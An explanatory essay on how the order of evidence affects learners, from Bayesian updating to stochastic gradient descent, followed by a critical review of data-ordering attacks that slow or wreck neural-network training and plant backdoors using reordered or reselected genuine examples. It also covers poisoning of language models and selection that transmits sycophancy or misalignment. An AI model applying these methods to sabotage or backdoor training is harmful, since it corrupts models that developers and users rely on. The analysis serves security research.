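# Manipulating learners through the order in which they receive evidence

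## When should the order of evidence make no difference?

Order manipulation is the attempt to change what a learner concludes by choosing the sequence in which genuine evidence arrives. A *learner* is anything that revises a belief or its parameters as evidence comes in, such as a juror, a neural network in training, a language model reading a document, or a formula on paper. The *sender* chooses the sequence. A learner is *order dependent* if the same evidence in a different order leaves it in a different final state. A sender who controls only the order can influence the final state only if the learner is order dependent. In *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, Sarnoff (2025) mentions everyday senders such as lawyers who decide when a jury hears each piece of evidence and news outlets that rearrange their stories.

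Most writers on rationality regard order dependence as a mistake. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly calls the norm the Commutativity of Evidence Principle. Under this principle, what it is reasonable to believe depends on the total evidence, not on how someone came to acquire it. Kelly's example of a violator is a dogmatist who, once he has an opinion, dismisses all later counterevidence as misleading. If two equally reliable authorities contradict each other, the dogmatist ends up agreeing with whichever one he asked first, which he may have chosen only because its office was closer to home.

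### Why order cancels in Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the formula in probability theory for revising belief in a hypothesis in the light of data. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that a belief of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4. Each piece of data multiplies the odds by its *Bayes factor*: the probability of seeing that data if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum:

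$$\log \text{odds}(H \mid e_1,\dots,e_n) = \log \text{odds}(H) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(e_i \mid H)}{P(e_i \mid \text{not } H)}$$

Each term in the sum is a log-likelihood ratio, which the statistician I. J. Good calls the weight of the evidence in *Weight of Evidence*. Good recalls that Alan Turing devised a unit for it, the deciban, during wartime codebreaking. The weight in decibans is ten times the base-ten logarithm of the Bayes factor, so a Bayes factor of 4 is about 6 decibans.

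Sarnoff's card task makes a good example. There are two decks of ten cards. In the version with 80% accurate signals, Deck A has eight blue cards and two orange, and Deck B the reverse. A spin of a wheel selects one deck, each with probability one half, and the participant then draws cards from it, putting each one back. A blue card has a Bayes factor of 0.8/0.2 = 4 in favour of Deck A, or +6 decibans, and an orange card counts for −6. Two blues and an orange therefore come to 6 + 6 − 6 = 6 decibans, which is odds of 4 and a belief of 0.8. The route differs from order to order and the destination does not:

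| Order of the cards | Belief in Deck A after one card | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue, blue, orange | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| blue, orange, blue | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| orange, blue, blue | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Sarnoff points out that only the starting probability and the net count matter, so two blues and an orange, in any order, have the same effect as one blue. A sender therefore gains nothing from choosing the order if the learner sees all three cards before deciding, but could gain a lot by forcing a decision after the second card.

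Counting every card as a fixed 6 decibans assumes that the draws are conditionally independent, meaning that once the deck is known, one draw has no bearing on the next. This is a weaker assumption than plain independence. Orloff and Bloom (2014), in *Bayesian Updating*, lecture notes from MIT, illustrate the difference with a die picked at random from a drawer of dice with 4, 6, 8, 12 and 20 sides and rolled twice. The rolls are not independent, because a 7 on the first rules out the two smallest dice and so makes an 11 on the second more likely. But they are independent given the die, which is enough to justify adding up the decibans.

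What if items depend on each other even given the truth? Then their individual weights shift with the order, but the total still does not. Suppose a second witness merely repeats the first, and the learner knows it. Whichever testimony comes first earns its 6 decibans and the other earns zero. Jacobs (2025), in *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision*, gives a short general proof. An update multiplies the probability of each possibility by a number for how well the evidence fits it, then rescales so that everything sums to one, and a product is the same whichever factor comes first. Jacobs applies this to two yearly bird counts that revise an estimate of the local species mix: the counts have an obvious chronology, and swapping them leaves the final estimate exactly where it was. (Some learners that do not follow Bayes' rule ignore order too.)

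### Exchangeability

Statisticians call observations *exchangeable* if their joint probability is the same in every order. In the card task, the probability of blue, blue, orange is ½(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2) + ½(0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.08, and the other two arrangements also have probability 0.08. The draws are still dependent, since a first blue card raises the chance that the second is blue from 0.5 to 0.68. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives an equivalent description for distinct values. If someone knows the values but not their order, all *n*! orderings are equally likely, so learning the actual order adds no information.

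Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, stress that in the Bayesian tradition exchangeability is a judgment rather than a fact about cards or urns. The person drawing from the urn has no information that would make the order relevant. They also review Bruno de Finetti's theorem, which connects this judgment to Bayes' rule. Any infinite exchangeable sequence has the same probabilities as one in which somebody first picks a hidden distribution at random and then draws every observation independently from it, as in the example of the two decks. Anyone who judges such a sequence exchangeable must therefore treat the items as independent given some unknown truth, and forecast the next item from the counts alone. *Exchangeable Processes* proves that a stationary process (one whose statistics do not drift over time) is exchangeable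 if and only if beliefs about its future depend only on past frequencies.

### When the order is itself evidence

Calling a learner irrational because its conclusions depend on the order of the evidence assumes that the evidence was exchangeable. Sometimes it isn't, usually because the world changes. *Learning to Act*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of estimating the price of a grocery item. Prices rise over time, so a recent price is a better guide to today's price than an old one.

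Suppose, in the card example, that there is a 10% chance between draws that someone swaps the decks, and the learner wants to know which deck is on the table now. Before each new card, the learner has to pull its belief *p* back towards one half, to 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*), because the decks may have been swapped. Bayes' rule then gives 0.56 after blue, blue, orange, 0.75 after blue, orange, blue, and 0.84 after orange, blue, blue. *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* derives the optimal rule for tasks of this type, and *Dissociable encoding of evolving beliefs and momentary belief updates* describes its signature as leaky accumulation, in which older evidence gradually loses influence. Weighting all the evidence equally is optimal only if the state never changes, and using the last item alone is optimal only if the chance of a change is one half, as *Individual differences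 in belief updating and phasic arousal* notes. A learner that mistakes a stable world for a volatile one will therefore favour late evidence, which is reasonable given what it believes.

A sender's choice of order can also be informative, but only if it depends on which deck the cards came from. Suppose a sender holds two blue cards and an orange one and always shows the orange first. The sequence is no longer exchangeable, since one arrangement is certain and the others are impossible. But the sender would have arranged those three cards the same way whichever deck they came from, so the arrangement has a Bayes factor of 1 and the right belief is still 0.8. Now suppose the sender knows the deck, and always opens with a blue card if it is Deck A but shuffles if it is Deck B. A blue opening then has probability 1 under A and 2/3 under B, so the odds rise from 4 to 6 and the belief to 0.86.

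Ordinary language has a mild version of this. In Jacobs's example, Bob seems a nice guy if we hear "Alice is sick" and then "Bob visits Alice", but perhaps less so if we hear them in the reverse order. Jacobs presents this as a mismatch between human minds and Bayesian updating. That seems a little hasty, because speakers usually relate events in the order they happened, so the two versions arguably convey different messages.

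Kelly points out that people scrutinise evidence against their current view harder than evidence for it, and that the extra scrutiny often turns up real flaws or plausible alternative explanations. Someone who met the same studies in a different order would have scrutinised different ones and thought of different alternatives. On Kelly's account, the two people no longer share the same total evidence, because evidence in the broad sense includes the hypotheses a person is aware of. Both can be reasonable, at least until they learn how order affects scrutiny. They should then become less confident in whatever they believed first. A sender can therefore still have some influence over a learner who violates no principle, because an early item can steer what the learner looks for.

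### A learner that moves a fixed fraction

Now take a learner that is order dependent by construction. It holds a belief *b* between 0 and 1. When a signal *s* arrives, either 0 or 1, it moves a fixed fraction α of the way from *b* towards *s*:

$$b_{\text{new}} = b + \alpha\,(s - b)$$

Suppose a learner starts with a belief of 0.5 and moves it halfway toward each new signal. The signals 1, 1, 0, 0 take the belief to 0.75, 0.875, 0.438 and finally 0.219, while the signals 0, 0, 1, 1 take it to 0.25, 0.125, 0.563 and finally 0.781. A Bayesian who started with even odds and regarded the four signals as exchangeable and equally accurate would finish at 0.5 both times.

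The gap arises because the four updates give the signals unequal weights. Written as one sum, the final belief is a weighted average, with weight 1/16 on the starting belief and 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 on the four signals in order. The weights on the signals are the learner's *position weights*, which measure how much an item at each position contributes to the final state. In general, the *i*-th of *n* signals has weight α(1 − α)^(n−i), so each new signal multiplies the weights of all earlier ones by 1 − α. A learner shows *recency* when late items influence the final state more than early ones, as they do here.

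The opposite pattern is *primacy*, in which early items count for more. It appears if the learner's steps shrink fast enough, for instance if it moves 1/2 of the way toward the first signal, 1/4 toward the second, then 1/8 and 1/16. The signals 1, 1, 0, 0 now leave its belief at 0.67, and 0, 0, 1, 1 leave it at 0.33. Kelly's dogmatist is the limiting case, with all the weight on the first item. A schedule between the two patterns has no order effect. If the learner moves the full distance at the first signal, half at the second, a third at the third and so on, its belief is the average of the signals so far, and every position has the same weight.

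The sender does best by putting the favourable items where the weights are largest. How much that achieves depends on the fraction and on the length of the sequence. With a fraction of 0.1, order makes little difference over four signals, and the two orders above end at 0.482 and 0.518. But the latest 22 signals carry about 90% of the weight, however many came before, so a sender with five hundred 1s and five hundred 0s can leave this seemingly cautious learner almost certain of either answer.

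This rule would be a poor choice for a juror, but it needs to store only one number and can keep up with a changing world. People may also follow something like it without noticing. *The commutativity of evidence* argues that when a person meets several disagreeing peers and shifts towards each in turn, the result depends on the order of the meetings.

### Reordering, withholding, repeating and lying

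A sender has ways to manipulate learners besides choosing the order, and they work on different learners. The table below uses the earlier example of two blue cards and one orange, with a sender who wants belief in Deck A to be as high as possible. The Bayesian learner assumes every card is a fresh, honest draw. The other learner moves its belief halfway towards each card's value (1 for blue, 0 for orange). Both start at 0.5.

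| What the sender does | Cards shown | Trusting Bayesian | Fixed-fraction learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | blue, orange, blue | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Reorders | orange, blue, blue | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Withholds the orange | blue, blue | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Repeats a blue as if new | blue, orange, blue, blue | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Lies about the orange | blue, blue, blue | 0.98 | 0.94 |

Reordering is the only one of the four manipulations that does not affect a Bayesian. It is also the hardest to object to, because every item is genuine and appears exactly once, so an auditor who checks the evidence item by item will find nothing wrong. Withholding is easier to object to because some of the evidence is missing. In Kelly's example, an informant passes on everything unflattering about a man called Leopold and keeps back the rest. The listener's low opinion of Leopold is reasonable given what he has heard,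 but he would have to revise it if he learned that the informant had been selective.

Ordering evidence can have the same effect as withholding it if the reader stops before the end. A reader who stops after ten pages never sees what the sender put on page eleven, so even a Bayesian who stops early is vulnerable to manipulation through order.

### Training and prompting

Neural networks learn by a rule similar to the fixed-fraction rule. A network computes its outputs using many adjustable numbers, its *parameters*. In *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), as Tian (2018) describes it, each step processes an example and adjusts the parameters in the direction that would most reduce the error on that example. A step-size setting controls how far they move. If the network is a single number *b* and the error is half the squared distance between *b* and the signal, SGD is exactly the fixed-fraction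 rule, with α as the step size.

In practice, each update averages the adjustments from a small group of examples, called a *batch*. The order within a batch therefore makes no difference, but the order of the batches and the choice of which examples share one can still matter. One pass through the whole training set is an *epoch*, and training may run for many. Repetition does not by itself remove the effect of order. If the halfway learner sees 1, 1, 0, 0 over and over, its belief at the end of each epoch settles at 0.2, compared with 0.8 for 0, 0, 1, 1.

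In a real network, unlike in the toy model, the update from each example depends on the parameters at that moment, so the position weights are not fixed and can't be read off a formula. Researchers have to measure the position weights by moving or changing an example and seeing how the trained model differs.

A language model, which is a network trained to predict text, also receives evidence through its *prompt*, the text it is given before it answers. This is a question, perhaps with documents, worked examples or a list of options. Processing a prompt does not ordinarily change the model's parameters. The model converts the text into a sequence of word fragments and computes a probability for each possible next fragment, so the "final state" here is a set of probabilities over answers. The position of each fragment is part of the input. The same five documents in two different orders are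 therefore two different inputs, and nothing in the computation guarantees that they lead to the same answer.

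## How can an attacker damage a neural network by reordering its training data?

Training programs normally shuffle the training set before every epoch, and hardly anyone checks that the shuffle is random. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) is the founding work on *data-ordering attacks*, in which the attacker controls the order or sampling of genuine training examples without altering them. Earlier attacks on training had changed the data, added to it, or tampered with the network's initial parameters. By controlling only the order, Shumailov and colleagues slowed training, in some runs pushed networks back to random guessing, and in one variant planted a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger.

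### Who is in a position to do this

The attack code has to run somewhere between the stored data and the training loop. Shumailov and colleagues list several places it could hide: the part of the operating system that handles file requests, the disk, the software that draws random samples, the manager of a distributed storage system, and the code that fetches batches ahead of time. In a large project, different organisations may run these components, so the people training the model may not control all of them.

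A white-box attacker can read the network under attack and calculate its errors directly. The paper focuses mainly on the black-box attacker, who can't see the network and starts with no knowledge of the data. This attacker does see every batch, and needs the labels as well as the inputs because calculating an error requires the correct answer.

One reaction in the blog post *Manipulating a machine-learning method by feeding it doctored training data* (2023) is that this isn't very serious, because anyone who can change the order should be able to change the data too. A commenter replied with a counterexample in which someone submits a small code change that fixes the random seed (the number from which a program generates its shuffles) and describes it as making training more reproducible. The change looks harmless, and it lets its author influence the order but not the data. Another commenter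 imagined an attacker who changes the order in which a program crawls Wikipedia. Checking that every page is there and that nothing has been added would not reveal the attack.

The commenters are right that an attacker can have the power to reorder data without the power to alter it, but choosing a random seed gives much less control over the order than the attack Shumailov and colleagues built. A seed selects one of the shuffles the generator can produce, and nearly all of those are thoroughly mixed. Sorting the examples by difficulty requires code that keeps running inside the pipeline, and an attacker with that access may well be able to alter the data too. Reordering would still have the advantage of being harder to detect, since altered data no longer match the original copy.

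### Choosing the order

The black-box attacker trains a second network, the *surrogate*, alongside the real one. During the first epoch, the attacker passes every batch on unchanged, keeps a copy, and trains the surrogate on it. After that, the attacker ranks the examples by the surrogate's *loss*, a number that measures how wrong a network's output is, and feeds them to the real network in an order based on that ranking. The surrogate continues training so that its losses remain useful estimates of the real network's as that network changes.

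Ideally, the attacker would rank examples by their gradients, meaning the direction and size of the parameter change that each one would produce. Gradients take a lot of computation, so the attacker can use losses, which take less. This works because large errors usually come with large gradients, and correct answers with gradients near zero.

Shumailov and colleagues tried four orderings. The table shows each one for eight examples in batches of two, with the examples numbered from lowest loss (1) to highest (8).

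| Ordering | Batches, in the order the network receives them |
|---|---|
| Low to high | (1, 2) (3, 4) (5, 6) (7, 8) |
| High to low | (8, 7) (6, 5) (4, 3) (2, 1) |
| Oscillating inward | (1, 8) (2, 7) (3, 6) (4, 5) |
| Oscillating outward | (4, 5) (3, 6) (2, 7) (1, 8) |

The high-to-low order is the low-to-high order reversed, and the two oscillating orders are also the reverse of each other.

An attacker can apply these orderings to whole batches or to individual examples. *Reordering whole batches* means ranking the batches by loss and changing their sequence, while each example stays in its original random batch. *Regrouping* (Shumailov and colleagues call it reshuffling) means ranking the individual examples and cutting the sorted list into new batches, as in the table. In both cases every example still appears exactly once per epoch. A third type of attack, *replacement*, which the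 backdoors depend on, lets examples repeat or go missing, so it is as much a case of repeating and withholding evidence as of reordering it.

### Where the order enters the mathematics

Suppose a network with parameters θ trains on batch A and then on batch B, with learning rate (step size) η. Write *g* for the gradient of a batch's loss at the starting point, and *H* for its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. The first step takes the parameters to θ − η*g*<sub>A</sub>. The gradient of B at this new point is no longer *g*<sub>B</sub>. It is approximately *g*<sub>B</sub> − η*H*<sub>B</sub>*g*<sub>A</sub>, because the step on A has moved the point at which the network evaluates B. After both steps the parameters are

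$$\theta_{AB} \approx \theta - \eta\,(g_A + g_B) + \eta^2 H_B\, g_A$$

Swapping the batches swaps the letters in the last term and leaves the rest unchanged, so the two orders end apart by

$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2\,(H_B\, g_A - H_A\, g_B)$$

LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, goes through the same expansion step by step. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (2026) states the difference as a lemma and identifies it with the Lie bracket, a standard mathematical measure of how far two motions fail to commute. The same holds for longer sequences: *How iteration order influences convergence and stability in deep learning* (2025) derives that all possible orders agree to first order in the learning rate and start to differ at second order. For an epoch of *N* batches, Shumailov and colleagues write

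$$\theta_{N+1} = \theta_1 - \eta \sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j + \eta^2 \sum_{j=1}^{N} \sum_{k<j} H_j\, g_k + O(N^3\eta^3)$$

The single sum is the same in every order. The double sum pairs each batch with all the batches before it, and the attacker tries to influence this term.

A network with only one parameter makes this concrete. Give it two examples, with losses ½*a*₁(θ − *b*₁)² and ½*a*₂(θ − *b*₂)². Each example pulls θ towards its own minimum, *b*₁ or *b*₂, and the curvatures *a*₁ and *a*₂ determine how hard. Taking one step on each example gives

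$$\theta_{12} = (1-\eta a_1)(1-\eta a_2)\,\theta + (1-\eta a_2)\,\eta a_1 b_1 + \eta a_2 b_2$$

$$\theta_{21} = (1-\eta a_1)(1-\eta a_2)\,\theta + \eta a_1 b_1 + (1-\eta a_1)\,\eta a_2 b_2$$

$$\theta_{12} - \theta_{21} = \eta^2 a_1 a_2\,(b_2 - b_1)$$

This result is exact. Each example has more influence when it comes last, as it did for the fixed-fraction learner, which is the special case with both curvatures equal to 1. With minima at 0 and 1, a start at 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, the parameter ends at 0.505 if the 1 comes last and at 0.495 if the 0 does. This gap of 0.01 grows with the product of the curvatures, so if both are 5 the gap is 0.25. There is no gap if the two examples have the same minimum or if either loss is flat.

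The analysis so far assumes plain SGD, in which each update depends only on the current parameters and batch. Many optimisers also have a memory of earlier steps. The simplest kind, *momentum*, adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one. With momentum of 0.9 and both curvatures equal to 1, the example above ends at 0.46 if the 1 comes last and at 0.54 if the 0 does. The gap is eight times as large as under plain SGD, and the result is now closer to the *first* example because momentum has had time to repeat part of its push before training stops. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (2026) finds that, in general, this type of memory raises the order effect from second to first order in the learning rate. Cutting the learning rate tenfold then shrinks the effect only about tenfold, compared with a hundredfold under plain SGD. This matters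 for the 2021 experiments because their CIFAR-10 networks were trained with Adam, which has this type of memory.

LeDoux explains that an ordinary shuffle does little harm, even though the order-dependent term is always present, because the term's contributions mostly cancel. Contributions that point the same way add up in proportion to the number of steps, while contributions in random directions grow only as its square root. Over 10,000 steps of one unit each, the totals are 10,000 units and about 100. Convergence theorems for shuffled training rely on the same cancellation, and an attacker who sorts the data removes it.

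The formula is better at explaining why order matters than at predicting how much, because it is an expansion for small *N*η. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so with batches of 100 and a learning rate of 0.1, *N* would be 500 and *N*η would be 50. The neglected terms can then easily be larger than the one in the formula. The attack also sorts by loss to save computing time, rather than maximising the order-dependent term. For both reasons, the evidence that the attack works has to come from experiments.

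### Why the grouping matters more than the sequence

The formula suggests that an attacker who can choose which examples go into each batch should be able to do more damage than one who can only reorder the batches. The gap between two orders depends on how much the batches differ, and large random batches are all rather alike.

Suppose a model has one parameter and each training example's loss has curvature 1, with its minimum at 0 for half the examples and at 1 for the other half. A random batch of 100 acts like a single example with its minimum at the batch average, which is usually within about 0.05 of one half. The minima of two such batches typically differ by about 0.07. If the attacker sorts the examples first, one batch can be all 0s and the next all 1s, so their minima differ by 1. Swapping two sorted batches then moves the parameter about fourteen times as far as swapping two random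 ones, so an attacker who can only rearrange random batches has little influence over the parameter.

### Results on images and news articles

Shumailov and colleagues tested the attack on two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes), and on AGNews, a set of news articles to sort by topic. The targets were an 18-layer ResNet (a common type of image network) for CIFAR-10, a 50-layer ResNet for CIFAR-100, and a small text classifier for AGNews. The surrogates were networks that could not learn the tasks as well as the targets could. The table gives accuracy on test data, with the range over the four orderings. Each figure comes from a single run.

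| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Reordering whole batches | 78.2–79.7% | 51.5–54.0% | 90.4–91.8% |
| Regrouping examples | 26.1–31.0% | 18.0–31.4% | 56.5–89.2% |

Regrouping damaged the image networks more than the table shows. For each run the table reports the epoch with the best test loss, and under regrouping that was the first epoch, when the attacker was still only watching. In almost all later epochs the image networks did little better than random guessing, which has an accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. Because the table reports the first epoch for regrouping, the differences within the bottom row are also a poor guide to which of the four orderings does the most harm.

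Reordering whole batches appears fairly damaging on image data, lowering test accuracy by 11 to 12 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 22 to 24 on CIFAR-100. It had little effect on AGNews, where three of the four orderings finished slightly above the baseline. The attacked CIFAR-10 networks memorised their training data, scoring above 99% on it, compared with 95.5% for the unattacked network.

In the full results table of *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, reordering whole batches does little on the image tasks if the data are resampled every epoch. The large losses come from runs without resampling, which also freeze the data augmentation, the small random changes (such as cropping or flipping) made to each image so that the network never sees quite the same picture twice. A network that sees identical copies in every epoch can memorise them more easily, whatever their order.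 Much of the apparent effect of batch order therefore probably comes from the loss of augmentation. Regrouping examples into different batches still does great damage with resampling, so the main finding holds, and it fits the argument that random batches are alike.

Estimating losses more accurately apparently doesn't strengthen the attack much. Shumailov and colleagues found that black-box regrouping, which estimates losses with a surrogate model, worked as well as the white-box version, which takes them from the target itself. Any arrangement that makes the batches sufficiently lopsided may work. Shumailov and colleagues nevertheless regard their results as a lower bound, because a better surrogate would estimate losses more accurately.

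An attack that leaves a network guessing at random is hard to hide. One of the blog's commenters pointed out that people routinely monitor accuracy from batch to batch and would notice unusual changes.

### Attacking a single epoch

A less conspicuous attacker might interfere only once. Shumailov and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet for 100 epochs, ordering the data randomly in every epoch except the 10th, which they chose arbitrarily. They call this an *availability* attack, meaning one that makes training take longer.

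The worst ordering in that test put only one class of image into each batch. It erased most of what the network had learned, and performance had still not fully recovered when the run ended 90 epochs later. It is also the simplest version of the single-epoch attack, because sorting by class requires only the labels, not a surrogate model or losses. Low-to-high batch reordering in epoch 10 was milder, leaving performance about 3 percentage points lower at epoch 100. The error bars in this experiment show variation between batches within a run, so it is hard to say how far that gap exceeds the normal difference between two training runs.

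The one-parameter example can't explain damage that lasts this long, because each later step shrinks any existing gap and ninety clean epochs would erase it. But that example has a single minimum, while the loss of a real network has many valleys, and a bad epoch can push the network into a different one. A network can therefore forget individual examples and still carry the effects of one disruptive epoch for a long time. Position weights in real training need not rise steadily towards the end.

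### Killing neurons with the first hundred examples

*Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that targets the start of training by exploiting the *rectified linear unit* (ReLU), a common component of neural networks that outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the input is negative for every training example, the unit always outputs zero, no gradient flows through it, and it may never recover. Engineers call this a dying ReLU. It offers a possible route to primacy, since later examples cannot directly reactivate a unit that the first few have switched off.

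This white-box attacker knows the network, the loss function and the training data, as an insider or a compromised training service might. The attack builds a short opening sequence one example at a time. To choose each example, it tests every unused candidate from a pool of 5,000. For each candidate, it resets the network to its starting point, trains it on the sequence so far plus that candidate, and adds up the weights in the target layer. It then picks the candidate that gives the lowest sum, because lower weights are meant to push the units' inputs below zero. The rest of the training set follows, with every image and label unchanged.

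Li and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, with a simple fully connected network.

| Examples in the chosen opening | Accuracy after one epoch | After two | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean training) | 92.96% | 95.45% | 95.93% |
| 20 | 93.02% | 94.77% | 95.39% |
| 50 | 92.73% | 94.20% | 95.67% |
| 75 | 91.95% | 93.77% | 95.27% |
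| 100 | 92.06% | 93.82% | 95.04% |

Ordering the first 100 of the 60,000 examples cut the final accuracy from 95.93% to 95.04%, which means 496 mistakes instead of 407 on the 10,000 test images. That is a notable effect for control over a sixth of one percent of the positions. But each condition is a single run with one random seed, and the effect doesn't increase steadily with the length of the opening, since 20 chosen examples did more lasting harm than 50. Some of these differences may be no larger than the variation between ordinary shuffles. The gap for the 100-example opening also narrowed from 1.63 points after two epochs to 0.89 after five, so the network may have been catching up. Li and colleagues measured accuracy but didn't count dead units, so it is unclear whether the attack worked in the way they intended.

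The attack also requires a lot of computation. Choosing 100 examples from a pool of 5,000 takes about 495,000 trial sequences. If every update uses one example, that is about 25 million updates, more than eighty times the 300,000 examples that the victim processes in five epochs. In the same paper's comparison with altered data, adding 200 synthetic images with the same label left accuracy at roughly 86 to 88% in most conditions, even though the victim shuffled everything. For an attacker who can manipulate only a few hundred examples, poisoning the data is much more effective than reordering it.

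### Larger models

The closest result on the effect of order alone in transformers, the architecture behind modern language models, comes from LeDoux. LeDoux trained a small two-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 9,973. When the 300,000 training examples were sorted by answer, the network got 0.02% of them right after 5,000 epochs, compared with 0.01% for guessing. When LeDoux reshuffled the same examples every epoch, the network memorised all of them.

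The damage shows up only in the training score, because the shuffled network hardly learned to generalise either, scoring 0.30% on new examples. The sorted condition also used one seed. Still, the finding fits the image results, since sorting by answer is a form of regrouping. Each batch of 256 examples contained only eight or nine of the 9,973 possible answers, and the next batch contained different ones. LeDoux says it is unresolved whether anyone could control a model with billions of parameters this way.

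A literature search found no attack on a large language model that only reorders its training data, though it may have missed one. The closest studies are of poisoning, which alters the data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) gives its attacker no control over the order and inserts the poisoned documents at random positions. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) does vary the position, during *fine-tuning* (further training of an existing model) of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with eight billion parameters. Twenty poisoned samples were enough for a successful attack at the beginning of fine-tuning but not at the end, the opposite of what we would expect if later examples simply had more influence. Spreading the poisoned samples evenly worked best, and enough clean training afterwards reduced the attack's success to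 nearly zero. Position therefore matters in a model of this size, at least for poisoned examples. These studies don't show whether reordering clean examples could do comparable harm.

The black-box version of the 2021 attack would also be hard to apply unchanged to large language models. The attacker only observes during the first epoch, to collect a complete set of examples to rank in the second. Developers of large language models often make only about one pass through most of their pre-training text, so training would be nearly over by the time the attacker had seen everything. The attacker would have to either rank the text in advance, which requires access to the stored dataset as well as the stream of batches, or collect a limited stretch of the stream and reorder it before passing it on.

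## Can control of the order give a model hidden or unfair behaviour?

An attacker may want a model to pass every ordinary test and misbehave only when a trigger appears, rather than fail outright. The standard way to plant such a backdoor is to poison the data, for instance by stamping a mark on some training images and giving them all the same wrong label. In the 2021 paper *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov and colleagues tried to plant one using only genuine images with their correct labels.

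### Imitating a poisoned batch

Each training step applies only the average adjustment from a batch, so two different batches can change a network in nearly the same way. The attacker works out the update that a poisoned batch would cause, then looks for genuine examples that together cause a similar update. Training on these examples changes the network roughly as the poisoned batch would have, even though none of the data is poisoned.

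Suppose a model has two parameters and the poisoned batch would move them by (1, 1). One genuine example would move them by (3, 0) and another by (−1, 2). Neither example resembles the poison, but a batch of both would move the parameters by the average of the two updates, which is (1, 1).

This works only if some combination of genuine examples produces the required update. If every genuine example moves the second parameter twice as far as the first, no batch can produce an update of (1, 1), and the closest it can get is (0.6, 1.2). Shumailov and colleagues discuss a case like this and therefore assume that the gradients vary in every direction. A real network can't satisfy that assumption exactly. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, while VGG16, the image network in their backdoor experiments, has millions of parameters, so no batch can produce an update in most directions. Their claim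 that the attacker can introduce arbitrary behaviour into any model trained with SGD is therefore too strong. Only experiments can show whether a rough match is good enough in practice.

### How well the backdoors worked

The experiments used two triggers, each changing 30% of the image. One was a flag-like pattern over the whole picture, and the other was nine white lines that blanked out the top. The table gives the share of triggered test images that the network put in the attacker's chosen class. "With access" means the attacker could read the network, and "without access" means the attacker relied on a surrogate.

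| Training data | Batches of 32 | Batches of 64 | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, no attack | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| Genuine, flag trigger, with access | 91% | 77% | 69% |
| Genuine, flag trigger, without access | 56% | 49% | 68% |
| Genuine, white lines, with access | 34% | 25% | 22% |
| Genuine, white lines, without access | 18% | 17% | 16% |
| Altered images and labels | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

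The paper's main figures, 91% with access and 68% without, are each the best of three batch sizes. Success with the flag also varied a lot with the attacker's target class, with standard deviations of 13 to 23 percentage points, so the differences along the "without access" row probably mean little. The white lines are a more sobering result because they barely beat chance without access. This suggests that genuine images can imitate some poisons much better than others.

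Accuracy on ordinary test images stayed between 78% and 83%, about the same as without an attack, so a routine accuracy check would not reveal the backdoor. But the backdoor was fairly crude. With the flag, batches of 32 and no access, the network misclassified 79% of triggered images but put only 56% in the chosen class, so more than a fifth went into some other wrong class.

Shumailov and colleagues also changed the label that a network gave to one particular image, without training on a doctored copy of it. Two of the four networks switched within three to five batches, a third took ten, and VGG16 took about fifty. Text was harder to attack. In a small text classifier, a trigger of fifty commas worked 69% of the time with batches of 32 and 5% with batches of 128. With no attack, the rates were 16% and 0.2%.

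All the backdoor figures come from networks that had just trained on the attacker's batches, which is the most favourable time to measure success. The figures don't show how long a backdoor would last under further clean training.

### Is this only a change of order?

The paper's abstract says the attacks change only the order in which data arrive. This is true of regrouping but not of the backdoors, which rely on replacement. They can therefore keep the network from ever seeing certain examples, as *Sampling without Replacement Leads to Faster Rates in Finite-Sum Minimax Optimization* (2022) points out.

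Reordering examples leaves the first-order total of an epoch's updates unchanged, while replacing some of them can change it. Suppose 100 examples each push a parameter up by 1 and another 100 push it down by 1. An attacker who has to use every example once can leave twenty upward examples until the end, but the other 180 then have a net push of −20, so the total is still zero. An attacker who can repeat those twenty in place of twenty downward ones gets a total of +40. A pure permutation can work only if the network gives late examples more weight.

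Choosing which genuine examples a model sees can strongly influence it, even without control over their order. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes picking 25,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers out of 740,000 to pass on sycophancy or misalignment to a language model. The effects of such selection carry over to models other than the one that scored the pairs. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* points to earlier experiments in which datasets transmitted signals that nobody could see in individual examples. Some of the power of the 2021 backdoors may therefore come from selection, and the published results don't separate its effect from that of order.

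Reordering the training data alone probably can't bring a network to an exact set of chosen parameters. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) considers a forger who wants to fake a record of training that ends at someone else's model, and concludes that reordering the batches is unlikely to achieve this. That doesn't rule out a backdoor, which requires much less than matching every parameter.

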